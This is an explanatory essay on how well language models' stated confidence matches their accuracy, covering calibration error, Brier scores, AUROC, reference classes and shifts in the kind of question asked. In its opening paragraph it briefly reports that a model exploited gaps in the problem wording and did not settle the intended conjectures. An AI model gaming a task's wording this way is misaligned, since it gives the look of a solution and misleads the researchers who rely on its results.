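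Thirteen of the 100 problems were excluded because they were not a fair test. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its scores, including two solutions by the model itself. In two others, the researchers' wording left out conditions, and the model exploited the omission without settling the intended conjecture. Three more were not clear true-or-false questions. The mean score on the remaining 87 problems was 61.7%, so if the scores had been accurate, the model would have solved about 54. It solved 9, or 10.3%, with a 95% range of 5.5% to 18.5%. The exclusions made little difference. Without them, 13 of the 100 problems counted as solved, and the mean score was 62.4%.

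The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Assigning 50% to every problem would have given a better Brier score, 0.25. The scores still carried some information, as the model solved 3 of the 61 problems it had scored below 70% and 6 of the 26 it had scored higher.

The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it scored at 50% or more, but this selection could not explain the gap if the scores were calibrated. Calibration holds at each score separately, so discarding the low scores does not affect it. For example, if we drop the 35% group from the thousand answers, 800 remain. Their mean score is 78.75%, and 630 of them are right, which is also 78.75%.

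Selection can still inflate the average gap of a model whose scores are unreliable. When scores are partly noise, the highest ones tend to belong to problems the model has overrated. The list also left out problems the model rated as hopeless, and a problem scored 10% can be overrated by at most 10 points. Including such problems would very likely have brought the average gap below 51 points. Khaitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not remove the effect of selection, and they cannot estimate its size without a list drawn up by someone else, with every score kept. Even so, selection doesn't make the scores above 50% any more accurate, and those are the ones a mathematician would act on.

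The study has two other limits. The model predicted whether it would solve each problem in one or two focused sessions, but the paper does not specify how much effort the model spent on each problem. The model also gave its scores before trying the problems, so it had no answers to assess. A score given alongside a finished answer might be more accurate.

### Questions about a folder of documents

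In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested confidence scores on finished answers in work like a junior financial analyst's. Six models answered 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each, using tools to search and read the files. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition and the whole collection in the "buried" condition. Sánchez asked for a score from 0 to 100 with every answer, and all but 14 of the marked answers had one.

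All six models gave most of their answers scores of 90 or more. The table covers only those answers.

| Model | Clean: answers | Clean: mean score | Clean: right | Buried: answers | Buried: mean score | Buried: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% | 118 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | 97 | 94.5 | 94.8% | 81 | 93.5 | 88.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98 | 94.8 | 92.9% | 85 | 93.1 | 91.8% |
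| Qwen3.8-Max | 105 | 94.4 | 95.2% | 76 | 94.0 | 93.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 122 | 99.9 | 85.2% | 103 | 99.0 | 79.6% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 104 | 97.6 | 85.6% | 101 | 97.4 | 78.2% |

Sánchez writes that models reporting 90–100% confidence are right far less often than their scores imply. His results support this for three of the six models, whose scores in this range were 12 to 19 points above their accuracy. For the other three, Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, scores in this range were within 5 points of accuracy in both conditions. Scores between 80 and 89 matched accuracy less well. In the buried condition, the six models together gave 95 answers a score in that range, and only 61 of them (64%) were right.

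He also reports that 120 of the 167 wrong answers in the buried condition (72%) had a score of 80 or more. That figure alone is weak evidence of a severe calibration failure, because 91% of all the answers that came with a number scored that high, so most of the wrong ones were likely to be among them. For a user who gets a high-scoring answer, the more useful figure is the percentage of such answers that were wrong, which was 18%.

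The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because it only checked whether an answer contained the expected text. For example, it rejected "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 of the 1,468 marked answers from wrong to right. Sánchez also found that two of the 41 questions were faulty when he compared them with their source documents. Under a fuller but provisional regrading, the 72% fell to about 50%. Some of the overconfidence in the table may therefore be marking error. With only 41 separate questions, the accuracy figures are also uncertain by at least 7 or 8 points, which is too much to rank the models, as Sánchez says.

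### Harder questions bring more overconfidence

Much of the variation between these results comes from how difficult the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which cut the number of law-school logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The percentages below are averages over the 11 models.

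| Question set | Questions kept | Mean stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| Reading passages (SAT-EN) | 173 | 82% | 94% |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| Guessing age at death (LifeEval) | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. The paper reports overall averages of 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but weighting its separate results by the number of questions gives about 81% and 72%. The gap is about nine points either way, so it is more dependable than the confidence or accuracy figures themselves.

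Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty is enough to explain it. Someone who says 75% for every question will be 20 points underconfident on a test where she gets 95% right, and 25 points overconfident on one where she gets 50% right. The same questions can also be easy for one model and hard for another. On the logic puzzles, four models got 95% to 97% right and had an ECE of 0.15 or less. The other seven got 29% to 45% right, stated confidence of 64% to 90%, and had ECEs from 0.32 to 0.57.

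Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote LifeEval, which keeps the task the same while varying the difficulty. A model might be told that an American man has reached 25, guess the age at which he will die, and state its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the real probability from official life tables, so chance in a small sample could not distort the accuracy. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%.

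Models that reason before answering adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means that confidence does not respond to difficulty. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 scoring 0.996. Some models had evidently memorised the life tables, including DeepSeek-R1, which used specific values from them in 71.5% of its responses. Memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the reasoning models' better results, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never used specific values from the tables and still scored 0.18.

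The conjectures produced such a large gap partly because they are hard. A problem is listed as an open conjecture only if mathematicians have failed to solve it. The model kept all its scores at 50% or higher, so it was almost bound to be overconfident on these problems.

ECE also depends on whether the questions are multiple-choice. Chhikara gave nine older models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first without options and then with four. Without options, GPT-4o got 35% right with an ECE of 0.450. With them, it got 73% right with an ECE of 0.037. Some of that improvement comes from the options making the questions easier, because they allow lucky guesses and rule out most wrong answers. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o already got 90% right without options, adding them raised its ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083. A supplier who tests with multiple-choice questions may therefore report a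 far lower ECE than users will get when they type their own questions without options.

Calibration can also change when the questions stay the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad comparisons in which prompt wording strongly affected stated confidence and no way of asking was best in every case. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

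## Checking whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones

If the system shows 70% beside each of the thousand answers, the scores are still perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check 200 answers has to pick them at random and will find, on average, 60 of the 300 errors. If the system shows its original scores of 90%, 60% and 35%, she can check the 200 answers scored 35% and find 130 errors.

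Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The original scores have some discrimination, while the constant 70% has none. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe this as the difference between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are wrong. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports a measure of discrimination alongside the ECE.

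### Computing the AUROC

The usual measure is the AUROC. To compute it, a tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and works out how often the right answer has the higher score, counting ties as half. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) credits this interpretation of the AUROC to Hanley and McNeil (1982).

Of the thousand answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong, which makes 210,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each of the 450 right answers scored 90% has a higher score than the 250 wrong answers scored 60% or 35%, which accounts for 112,500 pairs. Each of the 180 right answers scored 60% has a higher score than the 130 wrong answers scored 35%, which accounts for another 23,400. The two scores are tied in 53,200 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher score in the remaining 20,900.

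AUROC = (135,900 + ½ × 53,200) ÷ 210,000 = 0.77

If the developer displays 99%, 85% and 60% instead, the AUROC is still 0.77, because every pair compares the same way as before. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that no rescaling that keeps the order can change it, including temperature scaling of a single probability. (With three or more options, dividing the logits can slightly reorder the answers to different questions.)

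### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × (score_b − accuracy_b)². This is the calibration error, so despite its name, lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × (accuracy_b − overall accuracy)². It grows as the groups' accuracies move away from the average, and higher is better.
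- Uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy). Here the word refers to how mixed the outcomes are, not to any doubt in the answerer.

For the thousand answers, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The three groups contribute 0.02, 0.003 and 0.0245 to resolution, for a total of 0.0475. Changing the displayed scores affects only reliability, as long as the groups stay the same.

| Scores displayed | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
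|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60%, 35% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 0.1625 |
| 99%, 85%, 60% | 0.0353 | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 0.1978 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 99%, 97%, 95% | 0.1171 | 0.0475 | 0.21 | 0.2796 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to calculate and understand the terms. Reliability is how much recalibration would lower the Brier score, which for the inflated scores is 0.1978 − 0.1625. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score is for the recalibrated scores than for the constant one, 0.21 − 0.1625. The three terms combine to give the exact Brier score only if all the answers in a group have the same score. When a tester groups answers with scores from 80% to 90%, there can be a small remainder.

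The inflated scores have a better Brier score than the constant 70%, even though only the constant is calibrated. A miscalibrated score can therefore be more useful than a calibrated one. But the scores in the last row (99%, 97% and 95%) are so inflated that a user who takes them at face value would do better with the constant, even though they rank the answers just as well.

Some real systems' confidence scores do worse than a constant would. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. Its confidence scores had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the roughly 0.25 it would have received for showing 55.3% beside every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores did about as well as a constant, at 0.213 against 0.212.

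The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert explain that recalibration can, in principle, always fix reliability. It cannot improve resolution, but better information can. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) defines mathematically what it means for one forecast to be better informed than another and proves that being better informed improves resolution. For the distribution agreement, the missing definition of "Trademarks" would count as better information.

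### How well language models' scores discriminate

Yona and colleagues reviewed published results and found that AUROCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. One of the studies they reviewed, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), tested semantic entropy using ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.70 for the probability of "True". The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all now old.

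In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested verbal confidence in 33 newer models on up to 1,500 four-option exam questions each. The AUROCs ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.765 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. So scores can fall below the range that Yona and colleagues collected, and a model can answer well while its stated confidence does little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

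An AUROC is also less dependable when a model makes few errors. Opus 4.6 got 95.1% of the questions right, so its AUROC is based on fewer than 80 wrong answers. An overall AUROC can also hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science.

Bad record-keeping can also distort the measure. In the first version of his paper, Cacioli reported an AUROC of 0.530 for GPT-oss-120B. He later found that his software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the 1,500 answers because it could not read a confidence for them. On the 518 usable answers, the AUROC was 0.800.

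### Errors let through and right answers thrown away

A user can act on a ranking by choosing a cut-off and keeping only the answers that score at or above it. With the thousand answers, she can choose from three cut-offs.

| Answers kept | Right answers kept | Wrong answers let through | Right answers set aside | Wrong, as a share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 0 | 30% |
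| 60% and above | 630 | 170 | 70 | 21% |
| 90% only | 450 | 50 | 250 | 10% |

Raising the cut-off lets fewer errors through but also discards more right answers. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, describe the same trade-off for medical chatbots that withhold doubtful answers, and conclude that no single cut-off is best in every setting. The choice depends on how bad it is to show a wrong answer compared with withholding a right one.

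The AUROC summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of right answers kept against the share of wrong ones let through. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* calls this curve a good companion to the reliability diagram. The diagram shows how often answers with a given score turned out to be right, whereas the curve is built by separating right answers from wrong ones and then comparing their scores.

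Yona and colleagues calculated what share of its right answers a system that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to discard to bring its error rate down to 5%. The share is 52% at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. It drops below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95 or more, far above anything they found reported for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

These figures come from a simulation, not from a model's answers. The researchers generated 25,000 scores, drawing those for right answers from a distribution weighted towards high scores, Beta(1.8, 1.0), and those for wrong answers from one weighted towards low scores, Beta(1.0, 1.3). They chose the distributions to imitate an earlier study's results. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that the loss came only from the overlap between the two distributions.

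The simulation calculates the error rate over all questions, including those the system declines. At a 5% error rate, the system gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones out of 100 questions, and declines 59. About 12% of the answers a user receives are therefore wrong. On the same two curves, reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers. The 97% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curves near the top of the scale, so it is more a warning about the definition of "error rate" than an estimate for any real system.

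Results from actual models show how much the cut-off matters. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six models on about 1,270 questions each, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option.

| Model | AUROC | Answers scored 90% or more | Of these, wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 877 | 15 | 1.7% |
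| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 979 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 1,042 | 77 | 7.4% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 832 | 28 | 3.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 1,017 | 110 | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 199 | 6 | 3.0% |

The top two models beat the range Yona and colleagues collected, though choosing among options is easier than answering freely. Mercury Decide and Clef have the same AUROC, but a 90% cut-off lets through nearly three times as many errors from Mercury Decide as from Clef. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score of 90% can fall at a different place in each model's ranking. Kev 4B has the worst AUROC but one of the lower error rates at that cut-off, because it gives few answers such a high score. A supplier who advertises that 97% of high-scoring answers are right should therefore also say how many answers score that high.

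*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that the AUROC is harder to interpret than calibration and less useful for deploying a system. Mercury Decide and Clef partly support this, because a hospital could not tell from their shared AUROC what would happen at its chosen cut-off. But calibration would not be enough either, as the constant 70% shows, and poor calibration is easier to repair than poor separation. Yona and colleagues recommend showing the whole trade-off instead of either summary. For a user, the most practical version is a table like the one for the thousand answers, with the supplier's own counts at several cut-offs.

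Some systems apply their own cut-off by declining to answer. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested 28 models on questions about current Australian clinical policy without giving them any sources. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and got 24.8% wrong, a smaller share than ten models that were more accurate overall. One of those ten, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 2.2%, got 25.0% wrong and got 72.8% right, while Haiku 5.5 got only about 55% right. Counting only wrong answers would still put Haiku 5.5 slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

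Having a model decline questions when its confidence is low also doesn't prevent confident errors. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes six models that researchers trained to abstain when their token probabilities were low. The models still answered 39% of all questions wrong, and nearly all of these errors (36% of all questions) had scores too high for the method to flag.

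Yona and colleagues propose that a system should give its doubtful answers with an honest statement of doubt instead of withholding them. Users would then receive the right answers that a cut-off would remove, but the ranking would not improve. Of the 300 answers scored 60%, 120 are wrong, and a user who receives all 300 with the words "I'm not certain" still has to find out which ones are wrong.

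### What perfect separation would require

With an AUROC of 1, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a cut-off between the two groups would reject all the errors and keep all the right answers. It may seem that a system could produce such scores only if it already had the right answers, in which case it should not give wrong ones.

The argument works for yes/no questions. If the score shows that "yes" is wrong, the answer must be "no", so the system could reverse all its low-scoring answers and get everything right. Reversing answers also helps, though less, when the scores are imperfect. If the thousand questions were all yes/no, reversing the 200 answers scored 35% would turn 130 errors into right answers and 70 right answers into errors, a net gain of 60. A system with calibrated scores therefore has no good reason to give a yes/no answer that it scores below 50%.

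Open questions are different, because ruling out one answer leaves many others. Someone who knows that *The Origin of Species* came out in 1859 and that Isaac Newton died in 1727 can reject "Isaac Newton" without knowing who wrote the book. One division shows that 89 is not a factor of 8,051, but finding a factor (83 or 97) takes longer. Multiple-choice questions fall in between. Rejecting one of four options leaves three, though a system that could score every option perfectly would find the right one by elimination.

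Farquhar and colleagues describe a method that detects likely errors without the right answer, by checking whether a model's answers to the same question disagree. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names KRAS G12C and sometimes KRAS G12D, which are two variants of the same protein. These answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. But the disagreement also casts doubt on G12C, the correct answer, so the method is far from perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

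A confidence score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still require a great deal of knowledge, because the system would have to judge correctly whether each answer was right. It could do that without having the right answers to the questions it got wrong. If it could keep proposing answers and scoring them perfectly, it would find the right one whenever it proposed it. Otherwise, it could at least report that it hadn't found the right answer.

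Researchers disagree about whether language models can get close to this. Yona and colleagues suspect that models fundamentally lack the information to separate truths from errors perfectly. They cite proofs that no computable model can verify every truth, but those proofs cover all possible questions and don't establish how well a model could do on a limited set, such as tax questions. Other researchers think that models already represent truth internally and that better methods will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for rare facts, partly because classifiers trained to detect truth from a model's internal activity have generalised poorly to new kinds of questions.

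Cacioli's comparison of successive models offers some evidence that a newer model can be less confident in the errors it still makes. He took 80 questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 35% of them correctly. On the ones it still got wrong, its average confidence was 81.2, down from Opus 4.1's 89.1. But confidence fell about as much on the questions Opus 4.5 got right, from 85.7 to 77.9, so some of the change may be general caution.

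The AUROC can also rise without a model becoming much less confident in its wrong answers. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model corrected 82.6% of the older one's 321 confident errors. The newer model's confidence in the remaining errors was only 2.7 points lower. It also made 32 new errors, with an average confidence of 90.8.

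## Applying an average accuracy to one answer

Calibration and the AUROC both describe groups of answers, such as the 500 scored 90% in the hypothetical record of a thousand. A user usually has just one answer, which is already either right or wrong, and she has to decide what she can conclude about it from the 90%.

### The reference class problem

Suppose the developer sorts the 500 answers scored 90% by topic.

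| Topic | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Rare | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% |

The user asked what year a village church got its organ, a rare topic, and the answer has a score of 90%. The answer belongs both to the group of 500, where 90% of answers are right, and to the group of 100, where 70% are. A reference class is the group of past cases whose success rate we take as the probability for the present case. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many groups, and their success rates differ.

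The better figure here is 70%, because the rare-topic answers are part of the larger group and topic clearly affects accuracy. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics.

That advice soon becomes hard to apply because narrower classes contain fewer cases. Even with 100 answers, the 70% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way. If five of the 100 were about churches and four of those were right, the resulting 80% would be almost useless as an estimate. The narrowest class contains only the answer about the organ, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%.

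Classes can also overlap without one containing the other. Suppose the system is right on 97% of answers that are years and 70% of answers on rare topics. The answer about the organ belongs to both classes. The accuracy of answers in both classes could fall between those two figures or outside them, and the record may hold too few such answers to estimate it reliably.

### Two readings of "90% likely to be right"

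On the frequency reading, "90% likely to be right" means that 90% of the answers in some group are right. If the user acts on every answer scored 90%, she can expect about one in ten to be wrong. Strictly speaking, this reading gives her no probability that the answer about the organ, taken on its own, is right.

On the degree-of-belief reading, 90% measures how strongly someone expects this particular answer to be right. For example, a person who is 90% confident in the answer would consider 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is right. This reading applies to a single case, but the number depends on what the person knows. Someone who has seen only the score might reasonably pay 90 cents, while someone who has also seen the table should pay 70.

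Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the degree-of-belief reading of probability faces a version of the reference class problem, as do the other main theories. A theory can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, but then it doesn't help her decide what to believe. The statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person's beliefs are consistent, but they would be a terrible guide to the weather. Once we require beliefs to fit the evidence, we have to choose which success rate they should fit. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty, whichever reading we prefer, is finding the objective considerations that should constrain our beliefs.

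Hájek's own proposal removes part of the problem. He treats every probability as conditional on something. The answer about the organ has a 90% chance of being right given its score, and a 70% chance given its score and its topic. These statements don't conflict, so there is no need to ask which is the answer's real probability. Hájek concedes that the user still has to decide which one to act on. A sensible rule is to use everything relevant that she knows, as far as the record has enough cases to support it.

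Calibration links the two readings because it checks degrees of belief against frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid warned against treating a forecast 30% chance of rain as an estimate of some hidden "true" probability for that day. It is usually better to see the forecast as an estimate of the event itself, which will either happen or not. Likewise, the answer about the organ has no hidden "true" 87% probability of being correct, and a perfectly informed score would be either 0% or 100%.

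Dawid also proved a theorem about forecasters whose beliefs are consistent and who learn how each day turned out before forecasting the next. Such a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however badly the forecasts have gone so far. Dawid found this troubling, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and ought to allow for it. The certainty can also be mistaken. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting method is miscalibrated for some possible pattern of weather. In his construction, it rains on only 10% of the days with a 90% forecast. A forecaster's confidence in a score therefore cannot replace checking its calibration against a record.

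### Calibration within subgroups

A developer who knows that accuracy differs by topic can adjust the scores to account for this. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list as well as overall. The groups may overlap, and the list can be very long.

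They were concerned about fairness. A bank might give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The scores would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they would hurt the members who were likely to repay. If the bank's data can identify those members, multicalibration requires accurate scores for them too.

A common procedure searches each listed group for answers with the same score whose accuracy differs from that score. It replaces the score with the measured accuracy and repeats until no large gap remains. For the 500 answers, it would raise the score on common topics to 95% and lower it on rare topics to 70%, which would reduce the Brier score for the whole record from 0.1625 to 0.1575. The original 90% was already calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from separating right answers from wrong ones slightly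 better.

The procedure needs marked answers from every group. In the simplest version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' analysis, the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding more groups raises it only slightly. Halving the size of the smallest group, however, multiplies their upper bound on that number by 64, although they also describe a method that needs fewer answers.

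The developer also has to list the groups that matter. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, calibrated scores by topic for answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Among its answers on computer security, those scored between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with a mean score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. The researchers then divided these answers according to the reasoning the model had written before answering. Accuracy was 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it did not, although the two groups had almost identical mean scores.

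Judging from the figures, the weaker group had only about 34 answers, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 17 points. The researchers also picked this case as an illustration. Their broader results make it more believable, because calibrating by features of the reasoning as well as by topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. A user who can read a model's reasoning therefore has reason to trust an answer less when the reasoning goes back and forth between candidate answers, even if the confidence score is high.

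### Why no guarantee covers every answer

Dividing the groups further will not make the score right for each individual question, because some groups can only be found after the answers have been checked. Of the 500 answers scored 90%, 50 were wrong, and those 50 form a group with an accuracy of 0%. Only scores of 100% for each right answer and 0% for each wrong one would be calibrated in every possible group.

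Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, eight of which turn out rainy. The forecast was far too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have told those days from the others in advance. They therefore ask for calibration only in groups that someone could have identified from the data available at the time.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved related limits for prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain an unknown number. Suppose a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure, and the range is correct for 95% of patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if that group makes up no more than 5% of patients.

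Suppose a method must give each individual patient a range that has a 95% chance of being correct, without assuming anything about how patients' characteristics relate to their results. Earlier proofs, which Barber and colleagues restate, show that these ranges must be infinitely long on average, at least when patients' characteristics vary so finely that no two patients are exactly alike. Without assumptions, the method cannot rule out that a patient responds quite differently from the most similar patients on record, so it has to allow for almost any result.

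Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the ranges be correct for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to make the ranges correct for 99.5% of all patients. Then even if every failure falls within a single tenth of the population, only 5% of that group are affected. But the ranges have to be very wide, and the researchers proved that no method can do substantially better without making assumptions.

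Useful guarantees are possible when the groups are limited and named beforehand, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and there is enough data for each. They are also possible if we assume that similar patients have similar results. The theorems are about ranges for numbers, so they do not apply directly to scores on factual answers, but the practical lesson is similar. A supplier can reasonably promise a certain accuracy for medical questions or for questions in Portuguese. If it promises that 90% is the right figure for each question, it must be relying on assumptions, and the user can ask what they are.

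The limits matter less to someone with many predictions than to someone with one. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem across a large number of cases, even though they cannot solve it for an individual case. A hospital that handles thousands of answers can find the groups in which its scores fail and correct those scores, but the user with the church organ has too few cases to do this.

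### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the tested ones, but the mix of topics can change. The 90% in the example depends on having four answers on common topics for every one on a rare topic. If a local historian asks only about rare topics, 70% of the answers scored 90% will be right. If half of a user's answers with that score are on rare topics, 82.5% will be right. Separate scores of 95% for common topics and 70% for rare ones would remain accurate for both people.

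The questions can also all become harder. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research showing that the link between confidence and success changes when the overall success rate changes. Suppose the system with the thousand answers gets harder questions and answers 400 correctly instead of 700, but its scores separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as before. It still gives a score of 90% to 64% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones. That is now 257 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so only 72% of the answers scored 90% are right, although the AUROC is still 0.77.

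In practice, the ranking often gets worse too. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on much harder biomedical questions, ranking a language model's answers by confidence was close to random, with an AUROC of about 0.5. Some methods for correcting scores on new material rely on the ranking staying accurate when the percentages do not, so they would help little here.

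A score that does best on the supplier's test can also worsen the most on other material. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested programs that pick out names, such as those of companies, in financial text. One program's confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar material, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A small language model's AUROC was lower on familiar material, at 0.801, but higher on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721). Agreement among the language model's repeated answers was fairly well calibrated at low and middle levels on all the texts, but on news and tweets, accuracy dropped in the group with the highest agreement, where a user would expect it to be best.

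A confidence cut-off chosen on one set of questions also tends to work poorly on another, and it can fail by rejecting too many answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a Llama model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model answered 69.5% of them with a cut-off chosen on those questions, but only 28.8% with a cut-off from a different multiple-choice test. When the researchers applied a cut-off from one set of open factual questions to another, the system answered none of the questions in the second set.

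Calibration can partly carry over to new kinds of questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems, and the training also reduced their ECE on science and trivia questions compared with the best rival method, though clear gaps remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusted scores in some languages and tested them in others, where the ECE was 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. But another version of the method did worse than unadjusted token probabilities when it was moved between two sets of mathematics problems. A correction that helps on one kind of question can therefore do harm on another. The safest course is to mark a sample of answers to the new questions and run the calibration test again.

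### What one right or wrong answer shows

The user looks up the parish records and finds that the date for the organ was wrong. This one error does not refute a score of 90%, which allows for one wrong answer in ten. If the scores are accurate and she checks ten answers scored 90%, she has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one error. Four or more errors would be evidence against the scores, since she would find that many only about 1.3% of the time if they were accurate.

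An error is still some evidence against the score. To measure how much, we can compare the score with a rival hypothesis, for instance that only 60% of answers with this score are right. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an error if the rival hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of an error if the score is accurate. For a score of 90%, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4. For a score of 99%, it is 0.4 ÷ 0.01, or 40.

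How far the user should change her mind also depends on what she believed before. Suppose she gave the rival hypothesis a probability of 10% and otherwise accepted the score, so the odds for the rival were 1 to 9. A wrong answer with a 90% score multiplies those odds by 4, to 4 to 9, which raises the rival's probability to about 31%.

| | Score of 90% | Score of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error if the score is accurate | 10% | 1% |
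| Chance of an error if the real accuracy is 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio after one error | 4 | 40 |
| Probability of the rival after one error (10% before) | 31% | 82% |
| Right answers needed to outweigh the error | 4 | 8 |

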